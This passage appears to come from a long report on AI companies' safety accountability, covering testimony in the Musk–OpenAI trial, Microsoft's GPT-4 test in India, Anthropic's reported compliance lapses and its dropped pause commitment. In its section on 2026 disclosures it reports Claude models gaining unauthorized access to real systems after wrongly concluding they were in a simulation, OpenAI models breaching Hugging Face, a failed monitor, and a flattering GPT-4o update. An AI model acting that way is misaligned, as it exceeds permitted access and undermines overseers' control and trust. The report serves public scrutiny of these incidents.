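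TechCrunch reported that, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she accepted that building AGI probably required significant funding, but said that building it without the right safety measures would not fit the mission. The Mendocino Voice reported a narrower answer, that commercial products needed huge computing power but the mission did not necessarily need it. She may well have given both answers. The Mendocino Voice also dates the disbanding of OpenAI's Superalignment team to the end of 2024, about seven months after it happened. Press accounts of a trial are not transcripts, so a single reporter's version of an answer deserves some caution.

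The lawyers also got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion," OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She presumably called it speculative because, as far as anyone knows, she never worked at xAI. The answer hurt Musk more than it helped OpenAI, since he was presenting himself as the defender of safety. It didn't affect Campbell's earlier comparison, which was between OpenAI in 2021 and OpenAI in 2024.

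Campbell had also signed the staff letter that called for Altman's return in November 2023. She told the jury that she had feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her testimony suggests that not everyone who signed the letter did so out of confidence in Altman.

### Candor with the board

Until November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit directors were supposed to step in if executives neglected safety, but they could do that only if the executives told them what was going on. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023 who had voted to fire Altman, testified in a recorded deposition that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what he told them. She described "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on his behavior. According to TechCrunch, the board's grievances included that Altman had not told it about the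 decision to launch ChatGPT and had falsely told another director that McCauley wanted to remove Helen Toner from the board.

McCauley's most relevant testimony concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to Business Insider, she said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department had told him the model did not need a review by an internal safety board. This is more specific than most complaints about OpenAI's culture, and others could in principle check it, because lawyers often put their advice in writing. But McCauley presumably did not hear Altman's conversation with the lawyers. If he did misreport their advice, he might have been in a hurry to release the model or might have misunderstood a rule about which models needed a review.

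Musk's lawyers put the same allegation to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as something they expected to prove. He answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance who charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour, had not witnessed the events, so his answer is not evidence that they happened.

Toner, whom McCauley described as a target of the maneuvering, also testified that the directors had little trust in Altman. Shivon Zilis, another former director, supported McCauley's account about ChatGPT, saying the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company was releasing it without telling the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis's word alone would not count for much, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink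 and is the mother of four of his children, but McCauley has no such tie to him.

Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, is harder to dismiss as an enemy of Altman. In recorded testimony she complained of him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person." She said he was sometimes deceptive and had undermined her. But she also said that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for removing him, and had feared that the company would collapse. She now runs a competing AI company, which gives her some reason to criticize him but no reason to say she wanted him to stay.

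Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings." Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's lawyers confronted him during cross-examination with the testimony of Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever. Altman disagreed with how the lawyer characterized some of it and asked to see the testimony itself. The judge reminded jurors that lawyers' questions are not facts. The same caution applies to that day's coverage, because some of its harshest phrases come from the questions.

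If Altman did mislead his directors, outsiders have a reason to discount his public explanations, but they still wouldn't know what he was hiding or whether it concerned safety. TechCrunch reported that Sutskever and Murati had complained about his conflict-avoidant management style. A manager who tells each person what they want to hear will contradict himself even if he has no plan to get products past the safety staff. Murati's description fits that habit at least as well as it fits deliberate evasion of safety reviews.

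### OpenAI's witnesses on safety

Jeremy Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, gave the most direct denial, testifying that "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He said about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, and he described how the company trains models to answer properly and monitors them after release. As an AI safety researcher, he could judge technical work better than most directors.

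Kolter joined OpenAI's board after the GPT-4o tests, the end of Superalignment and the firing of Altman, so his experience can't rebut complaints about them. He was on the board for the o3 tests and the revision of the framework in April 2025, but directors see what staff bring to them, and testers who had only days for their work may not have told him so. He also listed a preparedness team among OpenAI's safety teams, less than three months before the company reorganized that work. His testimony makes it somewhat less likely that the team already existed only in name by then.

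OpenAI called Joshua Achiam, then its chief futurist, to testify about Musk. Achiam described a February 2018 staff meeting at which Musk explained why he was leaving. Achiam recalled that Musk wanted to build AGI fast because he feared that somebody else would build it first and misuse it. Achiam told him that this was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Achiam's colleagues Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and David Luan later gave him a trophy with a golden jackass, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." The American Bazaar reported that the judge would not admit the trophy into evidence.

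Musk's lawyers asked Achiam about his shares. KTVU reported that his stake was worth more than $50 million, and The American Bazaar that it was worth more than $10 million. Both can be true, and a lawyer may have asked about one figure and then the other. Either amount is a strong reason to want OpenAI to win. But Achiam described an event that dozens of people had watched, and Brockman, who also had a large stake, gave a similar account of the meeting. The trophy also supports Achiam's account, because Amodei had no reason in 2018 to invent a story for OpenAI's lawyers to use eight years later.

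Achiam's story is probably accurate, but it is about Musk's attitude to safety in 2018 and does not help explain OpenAI's decisions after Musk left. OpenAI's critics now give the company the same warning Achiam gave, not to race out of fear that someone worse might win.

Musk's testimony helped OpenAI's lawyers more than Achiam's did. He testified that running an AI company for profit creates a safety risk, and agreed that xAI had the same problem, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Asked about OpenAI's "safety card," an informal name for the safety report that accompanies a model, he replied, "Why would it be a card?", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) noted that he had also tried and failed to keep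 xAI's safety record out of the trial. His accusation that OpenAI neglected safety was therefore not very persuasive by itself, and the case on that point depended on the former insiders.

### GPT-4 in India

The trial also returned to the one specific complaint that Kokotajlo had made in public almost two years earlier, in 2024, about Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In a description of its safety practices that predates OpenAI's first framework, Microsoft said that the board's procedures dated to 2021 and that the companies had used them to review GPT-4.

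The first public traces of the Indian test appeared in February 2023, after Bing's new chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported signs that users in India had come across the chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models." This statement left open whether Microsoft had later put a newer model into the same test.

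In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, before its release. He said he had heard that Microsoft never got the safety board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after learning of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely. His account was second-hand, and Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied it. Shaw said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released a product based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a review.

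The named Microsoft spokesperson's denial was wrong, as the company admitted to the Times after the article appeared. The former employee had been right, though he was repeating what he had heard. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* dates Microsoft's confirmation later, after the New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026. That may have been a second confirmation, or the newspaper may have confused the dates.

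According to Madhyamam's summary of The New Yorker's investigation, OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead anyway. McCauley learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the 2025 brief, said that the incident was "kind of completely ignored." Windows Central also covered the claim that Altman attended the meeting and didn't mention the test, and noted that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft had not told OpenAI's leaders about the test at the time. If Altman didn't yet know about it, that would innocently explain his silence. Someone at OpenAI must have known of the plan, since OpenAI reportedly advised against it, but that person may not have been Altman.

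Campbell testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board evaluated it. She said the model itself had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful." Business Insider also placed the disputed release of GPT-4 Turbo in India. It probably merged two episodes, since the Indian test took place about a year before GPT-4 Turbo became public.

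Microsoft has conceded that a version of GPT-4 reached users in India without the review it had agreed on with OpenAI, so the sworn testimony adds little on that point. The reason is still unknown. Microsoft may have been hurrying to get ahead of Google. Its Bing engineers may have thought that a small trial did not count as a release, or may not have known about the rule. An email showing that a manager had refused a request for review because of a deadline would distinguish between these explanations, but neither Kokotajlo nor Campbell has described one. Because Microsoft deployed the model, even clear proof of its motive would reveal little about OpenAI's.

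The episode was a failure to follow a procedure that neither company had changed. OpenAI had no published safety framework to revise in 2022. If Kokotajlo is right that the board found out and did nothing, then nobody enforced the companies' rule when it was broken, which is more troubling than the test itself.

### The verdict

On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The law allowed him two to three years, depending on the claim, and OpenAI's lawyers had argued that he knew about and supported its plans for a for-profit business long before he sued. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal.

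To decide whether Musk had sued too late, the jurors had to determine when he knew enough to sue. They did not have to decide whether OpenAI had neglected safety or whether Altman had misled his board. They could have believed all of Campbell's and McCauley's testimony and still returned the same verdict, so OpenAI's win does not show that the jury rejected the former insiders' accounts. A victory for Musk would not have confirmed those accounts either, since he could have won based on promises made years before most of the events they described.

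### Oath, cross-examination and the choice of witnesses

The risk of a perjury charge makes people careful about specific statements, like McCauley's about GPT-4 Turbo, but much less careful about general impressions. Nobody could prosecute Campbell for saying that OpenAI became more focused on products, even if her former colleagues remembered it differently. An oath also doesn't settle a conflict between two people who have both taken it, as Altman and McCauley had.

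Cross-examination was more useful because it brought out Campbell's reason for signing the letter, the size of Achiam's stake and Musk's concession about xAI, which the witnesses had little reason to volunteer. An anonymous source never has to answer such questions in public, and someone writing a resignation letter can choose which ones to answer.

The lawyers decided who spoke and about what. Both sides played parts of McCauley's and Murati's depositions. Musk's lawyers used their clips to show that Altman's colleagues distrusted him, while OpenAI's used theirs to show that its leaders believed they needed enormous investment. Each set of clips alone would have given a different impression of what the two women thought.

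The choice of witnesses also left a gap around the policy changes themselves:

| Witness | Heard for | Time at OpenAI | There for the GPT-4o tests, May 2024 | There for the framework revision, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCauley | Both sides | Director, 2018 to 2023 | No | No |
| Murati | Both sides | Executive until 2024 | Yes | No |
| Campbell | Musk | Safety staff, 2021 to 2024 | Yes | No |
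| Kolter | OpenAI | Director since August 2024 | No | Yes |
| Achiam | OpenAI | Staff from 2018 or earlier to 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Altman and Brockman, who were defendants, also testified, as did Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board. All three held their posts when the company revised the framework. Like Kolter and Achiam, they might have been able to describe that decision from the inside, but all five had an interest in defending the company. KTVU reported that Musk's lawyers questioned Altman and Achiam about honesty, money and quarrels with colleagues. The lawyers had little reason to ask about the wording of the safety framework, because Musk was not suing over it.

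The trial did produce one piece of evidence about motive, but it was about a different decision. In August 2017, Brockman wrote in his private journal about a chance to "get out from Elon" and noted that "financially that would take me to 1-billion dollars." He recorded a wish for independence and a wish for money in the same entry, while the decision was still open. Years later, he might have remembered only the wish for independence. The journal became public because it concerned OpenAI's structure, the subject of Musk's lawsuit. Neither side had a use for whatever the drafters of the 2025 framework wrote to one another that spring.

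## Compliance lapses that companies reported themselves

Lawyers in Musk's lawsuit had little reason to ask whether OpenAI followed its own safety framework, but companies occasionally report their own lapses without being asked. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and in August 2026 it disclosed much more serious failures. These reports are good evidence that the lapses happened, but weaker evidence of why Anthropic then changed its rules. Outsiders have also raised other shortfalls that the company did not list.

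### The four lapses of October 2024

Anthropic published the list alongside version 2.0 of the RSP, after its first review of how well it had followed the policy. It said that all four lapses "posed minimal risk" and gave a reason for each. Anthropic described them as follows:

| Lapse | Anthropic's explanation | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | The extra days improved the tests | It clarified the interval and extended it to six months |
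| It replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy named in the policy without amending the policy | The policy was ambiguous, and the new tests were a better measure of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours | It removed the ambiguity |
| It left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of its tests | The risk of seriously underestimating the models was low | It began tracking such gaps |
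| It did not design its tests in one domain to establish the required "6x" safety margin | Its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence | It noted the problem in the new policy |

The last two lapses matter more than the three-day delay Anthropic listed first, because they affect whether the tests could have detected a dangerous ability at all. One missing technique was best-of-N, in which testers let the model try a task several times and count the best attempt. Repeated attempts matter because attackers can try as often as they like. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten, testers will usually miss the ability with a single attempt but will find it about 65% of the time with ten.

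The fourth lapse concerned a margin meant to keep a model that passed its tests below the danger threshold even after a sixfold scale-up. Anthropic admitted that it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead. It did not mention this lapse in its main blog post, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which said that tests had shown the models to be "sufficiently far from the thresholds". That may well have been true of the models of 2024, but people who read only the post learned about the three-day delay but not the uncertainty behind this claim.

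### Honest learning or a looser rule

Anthropic concluded from its review that it needed to track compliance better and that its policies needed "more flexibility". To improve tracking, it advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the teams that carry out the policy, which suggests that it was not only looking for excuses.

The evidence supports the second lesson less clearly. A delay of three days might justify a grace period of a week or two, but Anthropic doubled the interval between tests, arguing that tight deadlines lead to rushed, poorer tests. OpenAI's testers would probably agree, although more testers might have solved the problem without halving the number of tests. By Anthropic's account, none of the four lapses led to a stricter rule.

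Suppose two companies publish the same paragraph about a three-day delay in quarterly testing. At the first, testers noticed just before the deadline that poor prompts were hiding some of the model's abilities, and they took three more days to fix the prompts. The policy staff then concluded that quarterly deadlines encouraged haste. At the second, managers had wanted since the spring to test every six months, because quarterly tests interrupted their training schedule, and the delay gave them a convenient example of the problems with quarterly deadlines. Both companies reported the delay truthfully, so an outsider would need to know when someone first proposed the six-month interval to tell the two cases apart.

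Admitting a fault does not make a company credible about its reasons. Anthropic's admission that the tests were late went against its interest, but its explanation served its interest by making the delay look sensible and supporting the looser rule. The US Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), when it held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker.

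### The dispute over the next safety level

Outsiders raised a different shortfall in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The RSP's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) become stricter as models become more capable. In September 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that the next rules would be ready before it needed them. Opus 4 was its first model with ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic applied because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons.

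On the day of the release, a journalist pointed out that the RSP, which Anthropic had updated a week earlier, still did not define ASL-4, although Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and that since October 2024 the levels had referred to sets of safeguards rather than to stages the company had to define in advance. Anthropic later added that the current RSP did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist replied that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the threshold, and that the current RSP did not include them.

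The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying that the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This describes the procedure fairly, but it doesn't answer the complaint that few outsiders noticed the change. Anthropic had posted a marked-up copy of the policy that showed the change, but did not mention it in the summary of versions on its website.

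Anthropic also had a weaker defense available, that Opus 4 might not yet have reached ASL-3. The company called the ASL-3 protections "precautionary and provisional" because it had not determined that the model had definitely crossed the threshold. The defense is weak because the promise was meant to ensure that the next rules were ready when models came close.

On balance, Anthropic did not violate the policy in force in May 2025, but it did not keep its 2023 promise as originally made. At least one employee had treated that promise as firm. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that the company had committed to develop conditions for halting work beyond ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. Critics who doubted such promises were therefore being told from inside the company that they had misread the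 policy.

Anthropic could not have included this shortfall in its October 2024 list because the promise was not yet due, and it withdrew the promise in the revision that accompanied the list. A company that cancels a commitment before the deadline has no lapse to report on that commitment, however candid it is about its past conduct.

The same thing may have happened with a threshold in 2026. In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" the people trying to make them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said the new wording tracks the danger better. In August it reported that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Under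 the old wording, the company would have found it much harder to say that no model had met the threshold.

A dispute about security also depended on definitions. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* noted that the ASL-3 standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams, and argued that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, some of which supply Anthropic with computing power. Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic, replied that the May 2025 revision had addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard. The person he was answering concluded that Anthropic must count its suppliers' employees as insiders, and their executives as sophisticated ones. If so, Anthropic met its standard by excluding some of the most capable potential thieves from it.

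### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's later admissions were more damaging because they weakened one of its own findings. In February 2026, it had just judged that Claude Opus 4.6 remained below the threshold for doing the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it wrote that ruling out this ability in its models was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that its judgments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with version 3.0.

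On July 30 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. In one, the model reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment was real, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter to the company that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had begun reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

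The dates suggest that OpenAI's disclosure, rather than Anthropic's own monitoring, led to the discovery. Anthropic could still have kept quiet about what it found, and it tightened its rules afterwards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described wider monitoring of its internal AI agents. It also asked every outside organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

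The most serious disclosure came in the Risk Report of August 14. Anthropic uses filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters were off on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people used the platforms, and they had around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records of suspicious conversations. Many of the vendors that supplied the contractors did not screen them well enough to keep out even amateur weapon-makers.

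After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate safety exercises. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found no clear misuse. This is reassuring about the contractors if the model flagged the right conversations. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other problems of this kind that it didn't know about.

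In its first Risk Report, in February, the company rated the risk from its models as "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. It now says the rating should have been "low".

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses several other failures that Anthropic reported. AI companies try not to reward or punish a model for the reasoning it writes down, since a model trained that way may learn to hide its thinking. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally done this in about 5% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, and in smaller shares for several other models. More than once, it believed it had removed almost all the causes and then found more. It had also trained several generations of models on transcripts it meant to exclude, because it had set up a filter wrongly and nobody noticed.

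These admissions are hard to explain as preparation for a looser rule, because they embarrassed Anthropic and the failures they describe are reasons for more supervision rather than more flexibility. Mowshowitz, who was at first skeptical of the Risk Reports, ended up with a slightly better opinion of the company, provided it had not silently left out the worst.

Anthropic gave a copy of Claude access to internal messages and documents and asked it to look for omissions in a draft report assessing models like itself. Claude called the section it reviewed largely faithful, but wrote that one part was more reassuring than the record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about whether the models behave as intended. Claude is hardly an independent judge here, but Anthropic published the criticism and called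 it fair, which is stronger evidence that the incident matters than Claude's opinion alone.

### Admissions by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has reported failures of its own, including its models' breach of Hugging Face and a monitoring system that later failed to stop a model automatically. In May 2025 it also admitted that it had released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. In response, it promised a stricter rule that would let such concerns block a launch.

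OpenAI has not published a review of its compliance with the Preparedness Framework like the one Anthropic published in 2024. Google DeepMind was weeks late with the safety report for its flagship model in the spring of 2025, but outsiders, not the company, drew attention to the delay. The Next Web observed that no competitor had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its broken filters.

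The lack of reported lapses at other companies does not show that they follow their policies better. They may never have checked their compliance, or they may have checked and kept the results private. A ranking of the companies by published lapses would put Anthropic last, partly because it checked its own compliance.

### SB 53 and misleading statements

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made it riskier to give a false account of a lapse. The law bans the largest developers from making materially misleading statements about their compliance, and bans all frontier developers from making such statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

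Anthropic's "very low" rating from February shows how much the exemption covers. By the company's later account, the rating was already wrong when it was published. But if nobody responsible for the report knew that the filters were off, the company made an honest mistake and probably did not break the law. A prosecutor would need internal messages showing that somebody knew.

The law is also poorly suited to statements that are accurate but misleading. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The RSP's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, a related but not identical measure. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than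 too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording matched its best estimate, so it would be very hard to call it materially false, even though it made a close call sound settled.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, a Frontier Compliance Framework that its Transparency Hub lists beside the RSP. The ban on misstating compliance most clearly covers these legal documents. If a company misstated how well it had followed its voluntary policy, the attorney general would probably have to rely on the broader ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

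SB 53 penalizes the largest developers for failing to follow their frameworks, but it does not require them to publish a list of their lapses. A company that admits a violation may therefore be providing evidence against itself. This makes an admission in 2026 more clearly against the company's interest than one in 2024, and so somewhat more believable, but it also gives companies another reason to say nothing.

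### Assessors inside the companies

An outsider who can read a company's internal records could find lapses that the company did not publish. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Six METR staff now have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and less freedom to publish.

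In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic's right to redact has already made a large difference. METR had earlier reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report under terms that let the company veto the review or redact any of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But they had seen only the internal version of the report. METR then used its new access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found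 most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

METR's formal rights improved while the public saw less of its evidence, probably because METR had seen more information that was worth keeping confidential. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. But readers have to trust METR's conclusions, much as they have to trust a company's own.

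METR's statements are easier to trust because it kept the right to state its main conclusions freely, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers of the October 2024 list, by contrast, had no way to know whether Anthropic had left anything out.

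Outside reviewers can also leave a public record of how a company's report changed. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. One covered the section as METR had received it, and the other anticipated Anthropic's revisions to the public version. Readers could compare the two, which they can seldom do when a company revises its own report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to request such a review of the August report, although Anthropic had found that its February rating was wrong.

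The assessors mainly judge how dangerous the models are and how well the safeguards work, not why a company changed a policy. Staff with access to internal tools might still come across the reason, for example in an old draft that shows when someone first proposed a looser threshold. But discussions of launch dates and competitors are commercially sensitive, and the company could ask to redact them. The assessors also need the company's cooperation to keep their access, so they may be reluctant to publish a guess about motive without evidence.

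## Anthropic's own people on dropping the pause commitment

Anthropic has reported lapses in following its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In February 2026 it rewrote the policy itself and dropped its central promise, the pause commitment. Employees then explained and argued about the decision in public under their own names, so outsiders know an unusual amount about why staff wanted the change, but less about why the board approved it.

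### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that wording. It separated the safeguards Anthropic plans to maintain whatever its competitors do from stronger ones it only recommends to the whole industry, such as protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers. In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that are "not hard commitments". The new version did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

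The old promise had exceptions. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. Under the broader 2024 exception, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the catastrophic risk is contained.

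The new policy therefore changes what happens when Anthropic doesn't know how far along its rivals are. Anthropic might, for example, train a model that could double the pace of AI progress, be unable to protect it from state-backed hackers, and think there is an even chance that a rival is six months behind. The old policy would have required it to hold the model back, because it could not say that a rival was about to cross the threshold. The new one allows it to go ahead, because it has no clear evidence that its rivals are far behind. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so the default will probably matter more than the exceptions.

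In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence saying it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Any company is free to do that, and Anthropic had promised more in its old policy.

### Kaplan's explanation and the company's

Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told Time, in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. He said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that Anthropic was making a U-turn. He said Anthropic would match or exceed its competitors' efforts if all of them were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk.

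In the policy itself, Anthropic calls pausing a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

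Anthropic's other public statements put more weight on government. In its announcement, quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company said that policy had shifted toward "AI competitiveness and economic growth". According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

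The larger change is that Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it once required. City AM understated this by describing the change as permission to continue if a competitor had already released a similar system. The old exception already covered most such cases.

### Karnofsky's two design flaws

The fullest explanation came from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and posted his reasons on the forum LessWrong the day it appeared. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he wrote that he had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs), had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its RSP, and had begun pushing for this change a month later. He said that the views were his own and that he took "significant responsibility" for the decision.

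Karnofsky said the main reason for the change was to fix design flaws in the original policy. He did not present the change as a response to recent events. He did not think current models posed a high catastrophic risk, and he did not see the poor prospects for regulation as new.

One flaw was that the policy assumed a recognizable line between safe and dangerous models. Karnofsky described a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince anyone that it is high. Nine months after Anthropic added its precautionary protections against biological weapons, and despite a large randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought that if Anthropic had paused during that time, other developers would have seen an opportunity and the public would have thought the company was raising a false alarm.

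The other flaw was that the rules put pressure on the people assessing risk. The highest thresholds would have required protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore be "extremely damaging to the company". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

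Two other employees who supported the change emphasized different reasons. Sam Bowman wrote that Anthropic had "misjudged what the environment would look like" for government policy and coordination between companies. Drake Thomas wrote that strict thresholds had distorted priorities and incentives and did little to reduce risk in 2026. Each of the reasons explains part of the revision:

| Reason | Who gave it | What it explains | What it leaves open |
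|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Kaplan, the policy, Karnofsky | Why Anthropic will not promise to pause alone | Why the old exception for rivals was not enough |
| Weak regulation | The announcement, Bowman | Why the promise did not become a rule for everyone | Why the change came in February 2026 |
| Thresholds that are hard to measure | Karnofsky, Thomas, the policy | Why Anthropic stopped listing safeguards for future models | Why uncertainty led to a looser rule rather than a more cautious one |
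| Pressure to find risks low | Karnofsky, Thomas | Why Karnofsky wanted the change before a model crossed a threshold | Why outside reviewers could not have relieved the pressure |

These reasons depend on one another. Declaring a model dangerous would damage Anthropic mainly because its rivals would keep selling their own models during the pause. If all developers had to stop at the same threshold, Anthropic's staff would feel much less pressure to argue that a model fell below it. So although Karnofsky put the design flaws first, competition was a large part of why the design failed.

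A commenter on Karnofsky's post questioned the claim about regulation. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI models, which the main developers had said they would follow, requires them to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. That resembles Anthropic's old promise, but each company judges its own risks, so one under the pressure Karnofsky described could still find them acceptable. Anthropic's complaint makes more sense if it is about the lack of strong, independently enforced rules.

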